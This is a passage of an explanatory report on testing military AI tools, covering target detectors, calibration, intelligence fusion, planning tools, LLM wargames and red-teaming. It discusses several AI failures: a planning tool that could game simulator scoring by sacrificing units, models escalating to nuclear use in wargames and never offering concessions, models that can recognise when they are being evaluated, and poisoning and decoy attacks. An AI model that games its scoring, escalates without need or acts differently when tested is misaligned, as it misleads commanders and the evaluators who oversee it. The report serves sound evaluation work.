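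Odds give the same result more quickly. Before any flag, the odds that an object is a launcher are 1 to 99. The tool is 18 times as likely to flag a launcher as another object (90 percent against 5), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 99, which is again a probability of about 15 percent. To reach 50 percent precision with the same recall, the tool could wrongly flag at most 90 of the 9,900 other objects, or 0.9 percent. For 90 percent precision, it could wrongly flag at most ten, or 0.1 percent.

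Whether 15 percent is good enough depends on who receives the flags. An analyst with an afternoon to spare is much better off with 585 pictures than with 10,000, but the same list is dangerous for an officer who has seconds to approve a strike. Formulas that merge precision and recall into one number hide this difference. The guidebook warns that the most popular one, the F1 score, weights the two equally, which decision makers on most real missions would not do.

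### Results by condition, and on shifted data

An average over all conditions can hide a bad failure in one of them. The 299 error-free trials that support a claim of an error rate below 1 percent support it only for the mixture of conditions tested. A programme that wants the same assurance for each combination of three terrains, four kinds of weather, two sensors and three regions has 72 combinations to test and needs 21,528 vehicles. Even if the true error rate were exactly 1 percent everywhere, each combination would have about a 5 percent chance of an error-free run, so three or four of the 72 would probably pass by chance. Most programmes will have to choose the combinations that matter most for their mission and admit that they haven't tested the others.

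The best recent public example of such a test is in a European study, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), which ran eight families of publicly available detectors on the recordings with the Soviet tanks. The recordings are not public, so no detector could have trained on them. The test was lenient in one respect, because a detector only had to label an object "person" or "vehicle", so mistaking a bus for a tank did not lower its score. Even so, the best family only approached 30 percent in average precision. This score combines precision and recall over many thresholds and also requires the box to fit the object, so it doesn't mean that the detectors found 30 percent of the vehicles. Small objects seen from the air were especially difficult.

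The team also retrained the detectors on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities. Their scores rose on aerial video but fell on ground-level video. Because about four-fifths of the frames came from the ground, the overall score fell too, and a programme that looked only at that score would have rejected an improvement for drones. All the selected aerial video came from France and all the ground-level video from Norway, so the comparison can't separate the effect of camera position from the effects of location and weather. The 3,316 frames come from only 80 videos, so they amount to far fewer than 3,316 independent trials.

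*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses models that handle both images and text to look for systematic failures in image classifiers. It compares military vehicles with dog breeds. Military footage with varied backgrounds is scarce, while pictures of dogs in varied surroundings are easy to find. The study's Ukrainian set of military vehicles comes from frames of three public videos.

Subgroup tests cover conditions that the testers thought of. The last test of the model by itself uses data that deliberately differ from the training data, since the differences in war will be larger and unplanned. The best-known warning comes from an Air Force experiment around 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson said that a target recogniser had worked well with a sensor that viewed a single missile from an oblique angle. When it was given data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly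 above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding*. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear which of them caused the drop in accuracy.

Shaya isolated the effect of viewing angle by holding the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. When most vehicle types had training images at the test angle and a few had none, accuracy on those few fell from 22.4 to 9.0 percent at a 45-degree gap, because the network usually mistook them for the types it knew from that angle. Adding thousands of overhead pictures of familiar trucks but none of a new enemy launcher may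 therefore make the launcher harder to find.

Broad training data evidently helps a detector a great deal. *LEVIRDet* (2026) presents a detector trained on a very large set of overhead images in 159 categories. It scored between about 74 and 84 in mean average precision on four benchmarks it had not trained on, though these contain civilian scenes in which nobody was hiding. A programme can also adapt a model to a new region. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, a project that included the US Army's research laboratory, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to narrow the gap between the old region and the new one. This improved detection scores by 4 to 23 percent over training on the old region alone. However, the adapted model is a different model, so testers still need real, labelled images from the new region to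 test it.

Public figures for fielded military systems are few and hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven's first product, which analysed video from small ScanEagle drones in the Middle East, identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy a week into its combat trials in December 2017. The tasks and images behind the later figure of 60 percent were probably different, so it doesn't show that Maven got worse. Maven's training data also leaned towards deserts, and its success rate reportedly dropped elsewhere. A commander in a forest couldn't rely on either number without knowing the base rate, the false-alarm rate and the conditions in which it was measured.

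### Testing the stated confidence

Many tools attach a confidence to each box, and a headquarters may use it to decide which boxes an analyst checks at all. To test calibration, testers sort the tool's outputs into groups by stated confidence and count how often each group was right. An invented result might be:

| Stated confidence | Objects | Actual launchers | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 percent | 200 | 50 | 25 percent |
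| About 60 percent | 200 | 90 | 45 percent |
| About 90 percent | 200 | 120 | 60 percent |

The gaps are 5, 15 and 30 points, and their average, about 17, is the expected calibration error. The average understates the problem because the largest gap is in the group that officers are most likely to act on. The groups also have to be large. The observed 60 percent is accurate to within about 7 points with 200 objects, but with 20 the margin would be about 21 points, and the test could hardly distinguish a good tool from a poor one.

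Engineers can correct the display so that the last group reads "60 percent", but they need fresh data to check the correction. Even a well-calibrated tool may not be useful. In the 10,000-object example, a tool that gave every object a 1 percent chance of being a launcher would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find a launcher.

Calibration also fails when conditions change. The Air Force recogniser reported a success rate of about 90 percent when the real figure was nearer 25, according to the Defense One headline *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Calibration can fail even when the images look the same. In the earlier highway example, the share of correct flags fell from 90 percent to 8 only because launchers were rarer. A tool calibrated in the test area would still show "90 percent" on the highway. Testers should therefore check calibration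 at the base rate they expect in the theatre, and again once the tool has been there for a while.

Testers can evaluate language models in the same way. If a model writes that a unit has "probably" moved, they can collect all the model's statements containing "probably" and count how many were true.

### One report counted twice

Fusion exists because one weak report is seldom enough. Suppose the odds that a certain shed contains a launcher are 1 to 100. A radar report that is ten times as likely with a launcher there as without one raises the odds to 10 to 100. An independent radio intercept of the same strength raises them to 100 to 100, a probability of 50 percent.

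If the second report came from an allied headquarters that was only passing on the first, it contains no new evidence. The odds should stay at 10 to 100, a probability of about 9 percent, but software that treats the two reports as independent will still show 50 percent. If a third headquarters repeats the story, the software will show 91 percent, even though the correct probability is still about 9 percent.

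Real cases are often less clear, because two sources can share a cause of error without either copying the other. A camera and a radar might both mistake the same kind of crane for a launcher. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, suppose that two sensors each wrongly flag 5 percent of the ordinary ones. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same object in only 0.25 percent of cases, or about 25 objects. If both also correctly flag 81 of the 100 launchers, about 77 percent of the objects that both flag are launchers. But if both sensors wrongly flag the same 3 percent of ordinary objects, there are 297 joint false alarms, and the precision falls to 21 percent. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this difference, so testers have to run both on the same objects and count the errors they share.

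Testers can also check how the software handles repetition by sending one report through two or three channels, reworded and with different times of receipt. If confidence in the fused estimate rises, the software is double counting. To avoid this, it has to record where each report came from, and a summary that drops its sources destroys that record. A language model that condenses ten reports into one paragraph without naming their sources can therefore cause double counting when the paragraph is fed into fusion software, even if every sentence is true.

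Besides double counting, testers score wrong merges and outdated positions. No accuracy figures for military fusion software appear to be public, but there are anecdotes. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how American forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship because an AI system, drawing on intercepted signals and public data, had led analysts to believe the ship was taking nuclear parts to Iran. The incident shows that an error can pass from the software through analysts to operational forces, though a single case can't establish how often fusion goes wrong.

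### Records that have gone out of date

Fusion software also draws on stored records, which can become outdated. The main American store is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which holds basic intelligence on foreign forces and installations, target lists, and lists of sites that forces must not strike. It relies heavily on manual updates, and GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) reports that hundreds of intelligence, planning and operations tools are connected to it. One outdated entry can therefore appear in many tools, and it may look as if several systems have confirmed it.

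Some targeting data for places that had been a low priority, such as Syria in the mid-2010s, was 10 or 20 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, updating several thousand targets took more than a year. If 2 percent of sites changed their use each year (an invented rate), about 18 percent of ten-year-old records would be wrong, and a third of twenty-year-old ones. An image model that only confirms that a building is still standing can't correct these errors.

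The replacement, MARS, is meant to automate much of the updating. Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* reported that MARS was on track to be complete in early 2026, after which MIDB would retire. But MIDB is still the authoritative source under Pentagon targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, and the Los Angeles Times describes the full transition as years behind schedule. At least two systems that analysts use to record remarks about imagery have historically not been linked to MIDB. The missing link came up in the inquiry into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

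Testing for outdated records needs little machine learning. Testers can draw a random sample of records, grouped by age and type of site, have analysts check each one against new imagery, and report the error rate for each group. Grouping matters because staff tend to update records of mobile and dangerous targets first, which leaves fixed buildings with the oldest entries. Testers can also enter a harmless correction in an analyst's tool and time how long the correction takes to reach the target list. If it never arrives, they have found a broken link before it contributes to a mistaken strike.

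Software can warn users about old records, but a warning helps only if someone acts on it. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform had such alerts and that commanders in a hurry ignored them.

Old records can also spoil the test. Suppose an analyst labels a building "barracks" because that is its name in the database, engineers train a model on the label, and testers score the model against the database. The model's output, the label and the record will all match, even if the building is not a barracks.

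### From the sensor to the display

A tool can perform badly even when each of its parts passes its own test. Suppose the sensors cover 90 percent of the launchers in an area, the model detects 90 percent of those, the fusion software puts 95 percent of the detections in the right place, and 95 percent of these reach the screen before the launcher moves. The commander then sees about 73 of every 100 launchers, although the vendor can correctly claim a recall of 90 percent for the model. This calculation leaves out faults that no model test would catch, such as a wrong time stamp, a coordinate conversion error, or a display setting that hides low-confidence boxes.

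The direct way to find such faults is to park vehicles on a range, run the real sensors, network and software, and compare what the screen shows with what is on the ground. Testers should log the data at every link so that if a launcher disappears from the picture, they can tell which link lost it. Ranges are small, so testers also need simulation to cover thousands of other cases. The Department of Defense cautions in its guidebook that a simulation may miss important failures unless it runs the system's actual software on the intended operating system and processors. The government therefore needs to have bought the rights to use that software, but in some programmes it can't even query the AI model separately from the rest of the system.

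*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study of the Air Force by an expert committee, examined, among other subjects, how far the American forces had got with such testing. The committee's assessment of Maven was fairly favourable. One contractor had built a system that scored vendors' models against withheld test sets and cut evaluation time from months to hours. But the committee found that such testing tools were heavily biased towards computer vision and measured a model's accuracy in isolation. They couldn't yet fully test a whole system or the effects of integrating a model into it.

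The National Academies committee also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI, that the line between developmental and operational tests was unclear, and that the Pentagon's operational test office had published no formal guidance on AI. It added that nobody below the Air Force's top leaders had the authority to make the necessary changes across the service.

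Some of this is now out of date, because the Pentagon has since issued its manual and the developmental guidebook. Courtney's findings suggest, however, that the services still lack a common process. According to the guidebook, Pentagon rules require the services to validate their models and the associated data for each intended use, but as of February 2025 no official procedure for doing this with machine-learning models had been published. The manual also excludes generative AI, so it does not cover the last step if a language model writes the summary that the commander reads.

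## Testing tools that propose courses of action

A tester can mark a tool's identification of a launcher right or wrong, but the decision about what to do next has no single correct answer. One staff might send the nearest aircraft at once. Another might keep a drone overhead for an hour in the hope of following the launcher to a depot. A third might leave the launcher alone to save its own last missiles for an air-defence site. All three plans can be sound, depending on how much risk the commander will accept. The headquarters can carry out only one of them, so it never learns how the others would have gone.

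Testers of planning tools have no ground truth to compare plans against, so they use substitutes. They check plans against hard limits, ask experienced planners to score them blind, run them in a simulator, and give the tool the same problem repeatedly to see whether its answer changes.

### Hard limits

Some plans are wrong whatever the commander prefers. If an aircraft carries fuel for four hours and the plan has it fly out for two, wait for thirty minutes and fly back for two, it will run out of fuel half an hour short of its base. Software can catch this error, and can also check that the target is within the weapon's range, that the tanker arrives before the aircraft that needs it, and that no aim point lies inside a no-strike zone. These checks take little computing time and always give the same result for the same plan, so testers can run them on thousands of plans.

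A plan that fails a check is almost certainly bad, but a plan can pass and still be flawed, because the checker tests only the limits written into it. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, speaking after a trial in 2025, gave the example of a plan that paired an infrared-guided weapon with a target without allowing for cloud. A checker with data on range and fuel but not weather would pass that plan.

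Rules of engagement are harder to turn into code. Software can reject an aim point in a no-strike zone, but deciding whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive takes judgement. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with notes by experts in military law. In the legal part of the test, the law restricts the tactically attractive option, for example because of human shields or a protected site. One score counts how often the model recommends a lawful action, and another counts how often it names the rule that applies. The second score helps to identify a model that picked the lawful option by luck.

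The best commercial models mostly complied, but small models designed to run on field hardware had violation rates of nearly 70 percent. The team built the scenarios as dilemmas, so that rate doesn't predict how often violations would occur in routine planning. Li and colleagues also found that performance dropped sharply when they compressed models to fit such hardware, so testing the full model doesn't show how the compressed one will perform.

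### Blind scoring

Planners can judge things that a checker can't, such as whether a plan keeps a reserve or depends on the enemy doing nothing for six hours. To compare human and machine plans fairly, testers put them all into the same template, so that length and layout don't reveal the author, and shuffle them. At least two planners then score each plan independently. Blinding matters because an officer who dislikes the software, or who helped build it, may otherwise let that affect the scores.

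Even a perfectly blind score shows only that professionals find a plan acceptable. They may share a mistaken belief about the enemy, or mark down an unusual plan that would have surprised him. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals also disagree with each other more than one might expect. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which has worked with the Pentagon on testing language models.

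The benchmark covers mission analysis, in which a staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone drafts a course of action. A model receives ten to twelve invented documents about a crisis and writes a brief of up to 3,000 words. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the benchmark's ten scenarios. One requirement is that the brief keep an operation to protect civilians separate from a plan for regime change that nobody has yet approved.

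Four planners graded the same sample of 190 items. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they had passed half the items, any two of them would have agreed on about 71 percent. These were narrow yes-or-no items, and planners would probably agree less about a whole plan, so one officer's opinion of the software is weak evidence of its quality.

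A language model graded the briefs for the full benchmark, after it had matched the planners' majority verdict slightly better than the planners matched each other. The best of the 20 models tested, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main test, models met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, but only 33 percent when they had to infer it. They were especially weak at looking ahead, meeting 31 percent of the requirements about information the commander would need and 38 percent of those about decision points, where the commander would have to choose between branches of the plan.

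Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also subtract points for specific wrong moves, such as treating a doubtful attribution as fact. A brief that earned 60 of 100 possible points and made one critical mistake, worth 9, would score 0.51. The deductions matter because being complete and avoiding errors are separate qualities. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves, about three per brief, but ranked fifth on coverage. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine briefs in mid-sentence without any message, so a staff that received one might not realise why it was short.

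The benchmark includes no briefs written by people, so it cannot show whether 62 percent is better or worse than a tired staff would score. It is also poor at detecting invented facts, because the grading model is not given the source documents. A made-up grid reference lowers the score only if a requirement happens to cover it. About 60 percent of the unmet requirements were outright omissions and under 2 percent involved incorrect or unsupported content, but the second figure is weak evidence that the briefs contain few invented facts.

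### Winning in a simulator

A simulator can show how a plan's parts interact, for instance whether two columns reach the same bridge at the same time. The best-known early example of this kind of testing is *COA-GPT*, an Army Research Laboratory project by Goecks and Waytowich (2024). They gave GPT-4 Turbo a mission, a map description, a list of forces and excerpts from doctrine, and the model drafted a plan within seconds. They then ran the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, in which an American task force had to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective.

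Each version of the tool generated five plans, and each plan was run ten times in a game. The best version had a mean score 3.4 percent below that of a human expert, but it had help from a person, who gave it the same advice each time, such as sending both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. Because the game is mostly deterministic, the fifty runs provide little more evidence than five would. The expert had an advantage too, because he steered his units throughout the game, while the tool gave each unit a single order at the start. This may be why the tool's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did.

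The game's scoring shows how a plan could exploit a simulator. A plan gains 10 points for each unit that advances over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It loses 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and 10 for each that retreats over a bridge. If a unit crosses a bridge and is then destroyed, the net effect on the score is zero. If it destroys one enemy unit first, the plan gains 10 points. A commander wouldn't value soldiers this way, but software that searches for high scores may well find plans that sacrifice units for points. Goecks and Waytowich don't report that this happened.

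The simulated enemy was also easy to exploit, because its ground forces defended fixed positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. A plan that relies on a gap in the patrol would win every time in the simulation, but perhaps only once against a real enemy, who could change the patrol. Goecks and Waytowich wanted future simulators to give the enemy its own intentions and strategies. Until then, testers can vary the enemy's behaviour, repeat the trial in a different simulator and, most importantly, examine how the plan won. Simulation is probably better at rejecting plans than at approving them, since a plan that fails against a passive enemy is unlikely to do better against one that adapts.

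Newer systems can use more capable models. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes one design for producing plans automatically. It cites language models' performance in simulated crises as a sign that they may become important in military decision support. Any such system would still need a simulator that doesn't reward sacrificing units at bridges.

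### Asking the same question again

Two staff officers may describe the same crisis in different words, and the tool should give both the same advice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic to advise an American president during a confrontation with China over Taiwan. The models wrote their own recommendations instead of choosing from a list. The team ran 20 simulations for each model, collecting 20 answers to an identical prompt in each simulation and comparing every pair.

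The comparison used software that measures how much two texts differ in meaning. A score of 0 means the texts are identical, and 1 usually means they are unrelated. To calibrate the scale, the team altered ordinary texts and scored them against the originals. The average score was 0.08 after replacing words with synonyms, 0.17 after rearranging sentences, and 0.37 after changing the meaning. The team took 0.25 or more as a sign of real differences, and all five models scored above that.

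One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. A president who asked once would have received one of the two at random. The first recommended talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second proposed a hotline to Beijing, $200 million for automated ship defences, and permission to use flares and sound cannon against Chinese militia boats.

Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore set it to zero and reworded the prompt in 20 ways that kept its meaning. The answers still differed, but much less than before and roughly as much as with a temperature of 0.2. In the detailed results, changing the prompt mattered more than random sampling mainly when the changes were larger, altering the crisis, the countries or the model's role,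 and only in comparison with moderate temperatures. The paper's abstract gives the impression that this applies to rewording more generally.

The models tested are now several generations old, so the method is more useful than the scores. Consistency also doesn't measure correctness, because a tool can give the same bad plan 20 times, and two quite different plans can both be good. Testers should look for changes in the decisions that matter, such as which force moves and whether it may open fire. They should also include one change to the scenario that ought to alter the plan, such as destroying a bridge on the column's route, to check that the tool doesn't still send the column that way.

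### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared software directly with people in a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the second sprint, developers watched crews work without AI, built tools for them, and then compared crews that had the tools with crews that didn't. A larger experiment in 2026, called MASH, combined tools from the earlier sprints.

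| Event | Participants and task | Time to produce plans | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Six company teams and one Air Force team; matching aircraft and weapons to targets | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | Accuracy "on par" with people |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Six company teams and one Air Force team, with American, Canadian and British operators; plans with several possible paths | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes for people | Best tool 97 percent viable, people 48 percent |
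| MASH, May 2026 | Air Force and Space Force operators with software developers; battle management across several domains | "Significant acceleration", with no figure | Analysis "ongoing" in July |

Nearly all the figures come from the Air Force or from officers who worked on the programme, and those for DASH 2 are hard to reconcile. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, as calling the machines "16-fold faster", but sixteen minutes is 120 times as long as eight seconds. General Claude told The War Zone that the software produced ten options to the crew's three. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reported that it produced 30 times as many options as the human teams. The U.S. Department of War said two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about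 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. The figures may come from different tools or different tasks, but no public source seems to explain the differences.

A long list of options also isn't much use if many of them are bad. According to the U.S. Department of War release, one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of a tool's recommendations from 70 percent to over 90 percent, though the higher figure is only a prediction. At 70 percent, a list of 300 options would include 90 invalid ones.

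The claim from DASH 3 is much stronger. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an article on the Pentagon's media service DVIDS, reports that the best tool produced plans that were 97 percent viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent for people. A smaller, invented trial shows how to check whether a gap like this could be luck. Software produces 18 viable plans out of 20, and a staff produces 14 out of 20. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that the eight failures would be split at least this unevenly, in either direction, if it made no difference who wrote the plans. That probability is about 24 percent (p = 0.24), so the trial doesn't reliably show that the software is better, nor does it show that the two are equal. With twice as many plans and the same success rates, 36 out of 40 against 28 out of 40, p would be just under 0.05.

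DVIDS doesn't report how many plans the scorers examined in DASH 3, but a result can't round to 97 percent with fewer than 29 plans, or to 48 percent with fewer than 21. Even with those minimums, comparing 28 out of 29 with 10 out of 21 gives a p-value of about 0.0001. So if the percentages count separate plans, chance is a very poor explanation for the gap, though there are better reasons to doubt the result.

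The Air Force compared the best of several tools with ordinary human performance. If seven tools each had a true viability rate of 85 percent and each produced 20 plans, there would be about a 74 percent chance that at least one would score 95 percent or higher. The best tool's score therefore probably overstates its true viability rate, although picking the best tool can't by itself explain a gap of 49 points.

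The scoring is a bigger concern. DVIDS doesn't identify the scorers, define a viable plan or say whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. Trained operators failed more than half the time, which is odd. The problems may have been very hard, or the scoring may have favored the software. Ohlund describes the tools as weighing risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. If the scorers used much the same list, software built around it would nearly always pass, while an officer with a good idea but no fuel calculation would fail. Weather, the factor missing from the general's example, entered DASH 3 only when staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield, and it is unclear whether the viability score accounted for those effects.

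Outsiders can't check any of this without the problems, the plans and the scoring sheets. Secrecy is a weaker reason than usual for withholding them, because the Air Force held the sprint at an unclassified site and kept the classification low so that allies could take part. Ohlund also told DVIDS that his team observed no hallucinations, but how much this shows depends on how carefully the organisers compared each output with its sources.

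The 2026 events have added little public evidence about quality. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes the participants and purpose of MASH, and *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund on its early results. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions data on workload from another sprint, reported in September. It also describes operators and developers working on the same floor and changing the tools as they go. That is a sensible way to build software quickly, but it makes these sprints closer to developmental tests than to operational ones, because a crew that helped design a tool is a poor stand-in for one that first uses it in a war.

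### When more options mean more risk

The Air Force presents a longer list of options as an advantage, and it often is, but a longer list is also more likely to include a flawed plan. If each plan independently has a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that at least one of three plans is flawed is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. With ten plans, the chance is about 65 percent.

Suppose each plan a tool proposes has a 10 percent chance of being flawed. A commander who picks at random will then choose a flawed plan 10 percent of the time. The risk is higher when flaws make a plan look better, as when a plan looks faster than its rivals because it leaves out a refuelling stop. If every flaw has this effect, a commander who always takes the plan that looks fastest will choose a flawed one 27 percent of the time from three options and 65 percent of the time from ten. Testers should therefore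 score the top-ranked plan separately, because it can be flawed even when the average score across all plans is good.

Flaws may also occur together. If the tool has no weather data, cloud may ruin all three plans at once. The chance of seeing a flawed plan could then be as low as 10 percent, but in those cases the commander would have no sound plan to choose. Finding out whether people notice such flaws requires separate tests of the users.

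### Language models as national leaders

Much of the research on language models and war concerns bigger decisions than which aircraft to send. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had several models choose from a fixed list of actions in a simulated conflict and found that they tended to escalate. According to the summary by Shrivastava and colleagues, the models entered arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

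*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

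At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

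Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. That difference could still be chance (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.06). The model also escalated much further with a deadline, with its median peak rising from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. As Payne acknowledges, the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the stories may account for some of the effect. A tester can separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story by running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

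The 95 percent figure comes from models that were playing heads of state and trying to win a contest, so it doesn't show how often a planning tool would recommend nuclear weapons. Payne gave one of the leaders a risk-tolerant style and told the models that this leader was unpredictable, and at least one scenario warned that the opportunity might not come again. A model that escalates under those instructions may be playing its part well. A planning tool answers a narrower question, and people can reject its answer.

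In the study by Shrivastava and colleagues, the models that advised a president did sometimes recommend restraint, as with the destroyer. But they were older models in a milder crisis, so this doesn't prove that their advisory role made the difference. Testing that would require giving the same model the same crisis in both roles. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark (2026)* extends this testing from escalation to proliferation and arms control.

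The missing concessions may be the most relevant result for a staff. A planning tool with the same tendency could leave withdrawal off its list, and the commander would compare three ways of attacking without noticing the omission. Payne didn't test this, but testers easily could. They could take crises in which experienced planners consider withdrawal reasonable, ask the tool for ten options in each, and count how many of the lists include it.

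Such a count would be less reliable if the model could tell it was being tested. Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that frontier models can sometimes recognise an evaluation. A crisis between "State Alpha" and "State Beta" is obviously a game, so testers would do better to hide their test problems in the ordinary message traffic of a staff exercise.

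## Red-teaming the tool against a deliberate adversary

Most of the tests described so far do not use conditions chosen to defeat the tool. But an enemy will study which of his launchers get hit, change how he hides the rest and, if he can, corrupt the data the model learns from. Red teams try to find out beforehand what he could achieve.

### Three activities with one name

Armed forces also use "red-teaming" to mean having officers play the enemy and argue against a staff's plan, and Britain's Ministry of Defence publishes a *Red Teaming Handbook* on the practice. Security specialists use it to mean an attack on software, in which they try to steal a password, enter a network or change a database. But an adversary can attack a model through its data without breaking into any system. If a crew parks a fake canvas launcher in a field, the software runs as its engineers intended but gives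 the commander a false target.

A vendor can advertise a "red-teamed" tool after doing any one of these, so a buyer has to ask which one was done. If a network resisted a month of hacking, that doesn't show whether the tool can tell a canvas decoy from a real launcher.

The categories overlap when an intruder breaks into a database to alter training images. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) therefore sorts attacks by both route and effect. Bastian is an Army officer who manages SABER, a programme for attacking military AI, at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. SABER covers any attack that makes the AI perform worse, including one that arrives through a hacked network or a jammed radio link, but not one that merely crashes a server. A headquarters needs to know about both kinds of attack, since its screen is useless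 in either case.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose a tool finds 95 percent of launchers in each of nine kinds of hiding place but only 5 percent in a tenth, under one type of netting. If launchers are spread evenly across all ten, its recall is 86 percent. If an enemy learns of this weakness and moves every launcher under the netting, recall falls to 5 percent, although the model hasn't changed.

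Average recall is the sum of *w* × *r* over all the hiding places, where *r* is the tool's recall in one place and *w* is the share of launchers there. Testers choose the shares in a test, but the enemy chooses them in war. If he can put launchers anywhere, he can push recall down to the lowest *r*. If he has netting for only 60 percent of them, and recall is 5 percent under netting and 95 percent in the other nine places, average recall is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 95, or 41 percent. Testers therefore have to estimate what an enemy has the means to do as well as what would fool the model.

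The adversary also has to discover the weakness. If each disguise has a 1 percent chance of fooling the tool and he can try 200 independent ones, he has about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one that works, even though a reported detection rate of 99 percent would be accurate. He has many options to try, because even undetectable changes to a model's input can alter its output, as CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, notes. But he needs feedback to know which disguise worked, so a force should be cautious about publishing strike videos that show the software's detection boxes.

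### Planning and running the attack

The red team first writes down the adversary's goal, knowledge and access. Three invented adversaries for the launcher finder show how much these can differ:

| Adversary | Goal | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launcher crew | Survive the week | Which neighbours were hit | The look and position of its own vehicles |
| An intelligence service | Exhaust the analysts or discredit the tool | Similar commercial models and past strikes | Radio traffic and public text that the headquarters collects |
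| A supplier's disloyal employee | Make the tool miss one type of vehicle | Design documents | Training data or model files |

A defence that stops the crew may not stop the employee. A team that skips this step tends to test whatever attack its members already know.

The next job is to map the points of entry. "There are more areas of vulnerability than just the model," Bastian told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. His map for SABER covers the surroundings, the sensors, the data links, the stored training data, the model and the feed it receives in operation, as well as attempts to extract information from the model by querying it. A headquarters tool has further points of entry, including the documents its language model reads.

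The team and the system's owner then agree on rules. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a binding manual, requires a review of this agreement, including its lists of what the team may and may not attack, before government tests. For a targeting tool, the most important rule is to keep false targets out of real strike lists. The team can work on a copy of the network and mark each planted report with a tag that only the controllers see. They stop the test if they lose track of a planted report, if one reaches a live system, or if the staff has to deal with a real emergency.

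The team should run the attack with the version, settings, message volume and kind of staff found in the headquarters. DARPA, in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), notes that most published attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. Such an attack may fail in rain, at long range, or against an analyst who checks a second sensor. But a modest fault in the model may do great damage when headquarters staff are tired. So the team measures precision and recall, and also whether the commander chose the right target, chose a false one or decided too late.

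Engineers then fix what they can, and the team attacks again. The team should withhold some of its attacks from the developers, just as testers withhold images. A model trained on a set of decoys will probably recognise them, but that doesn't show it can recognise new ones. The team also repeats the ordinary tests, because a model that has learned to ignore decoys may also have learned to ignore some real launchers.

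### Entry points and defences

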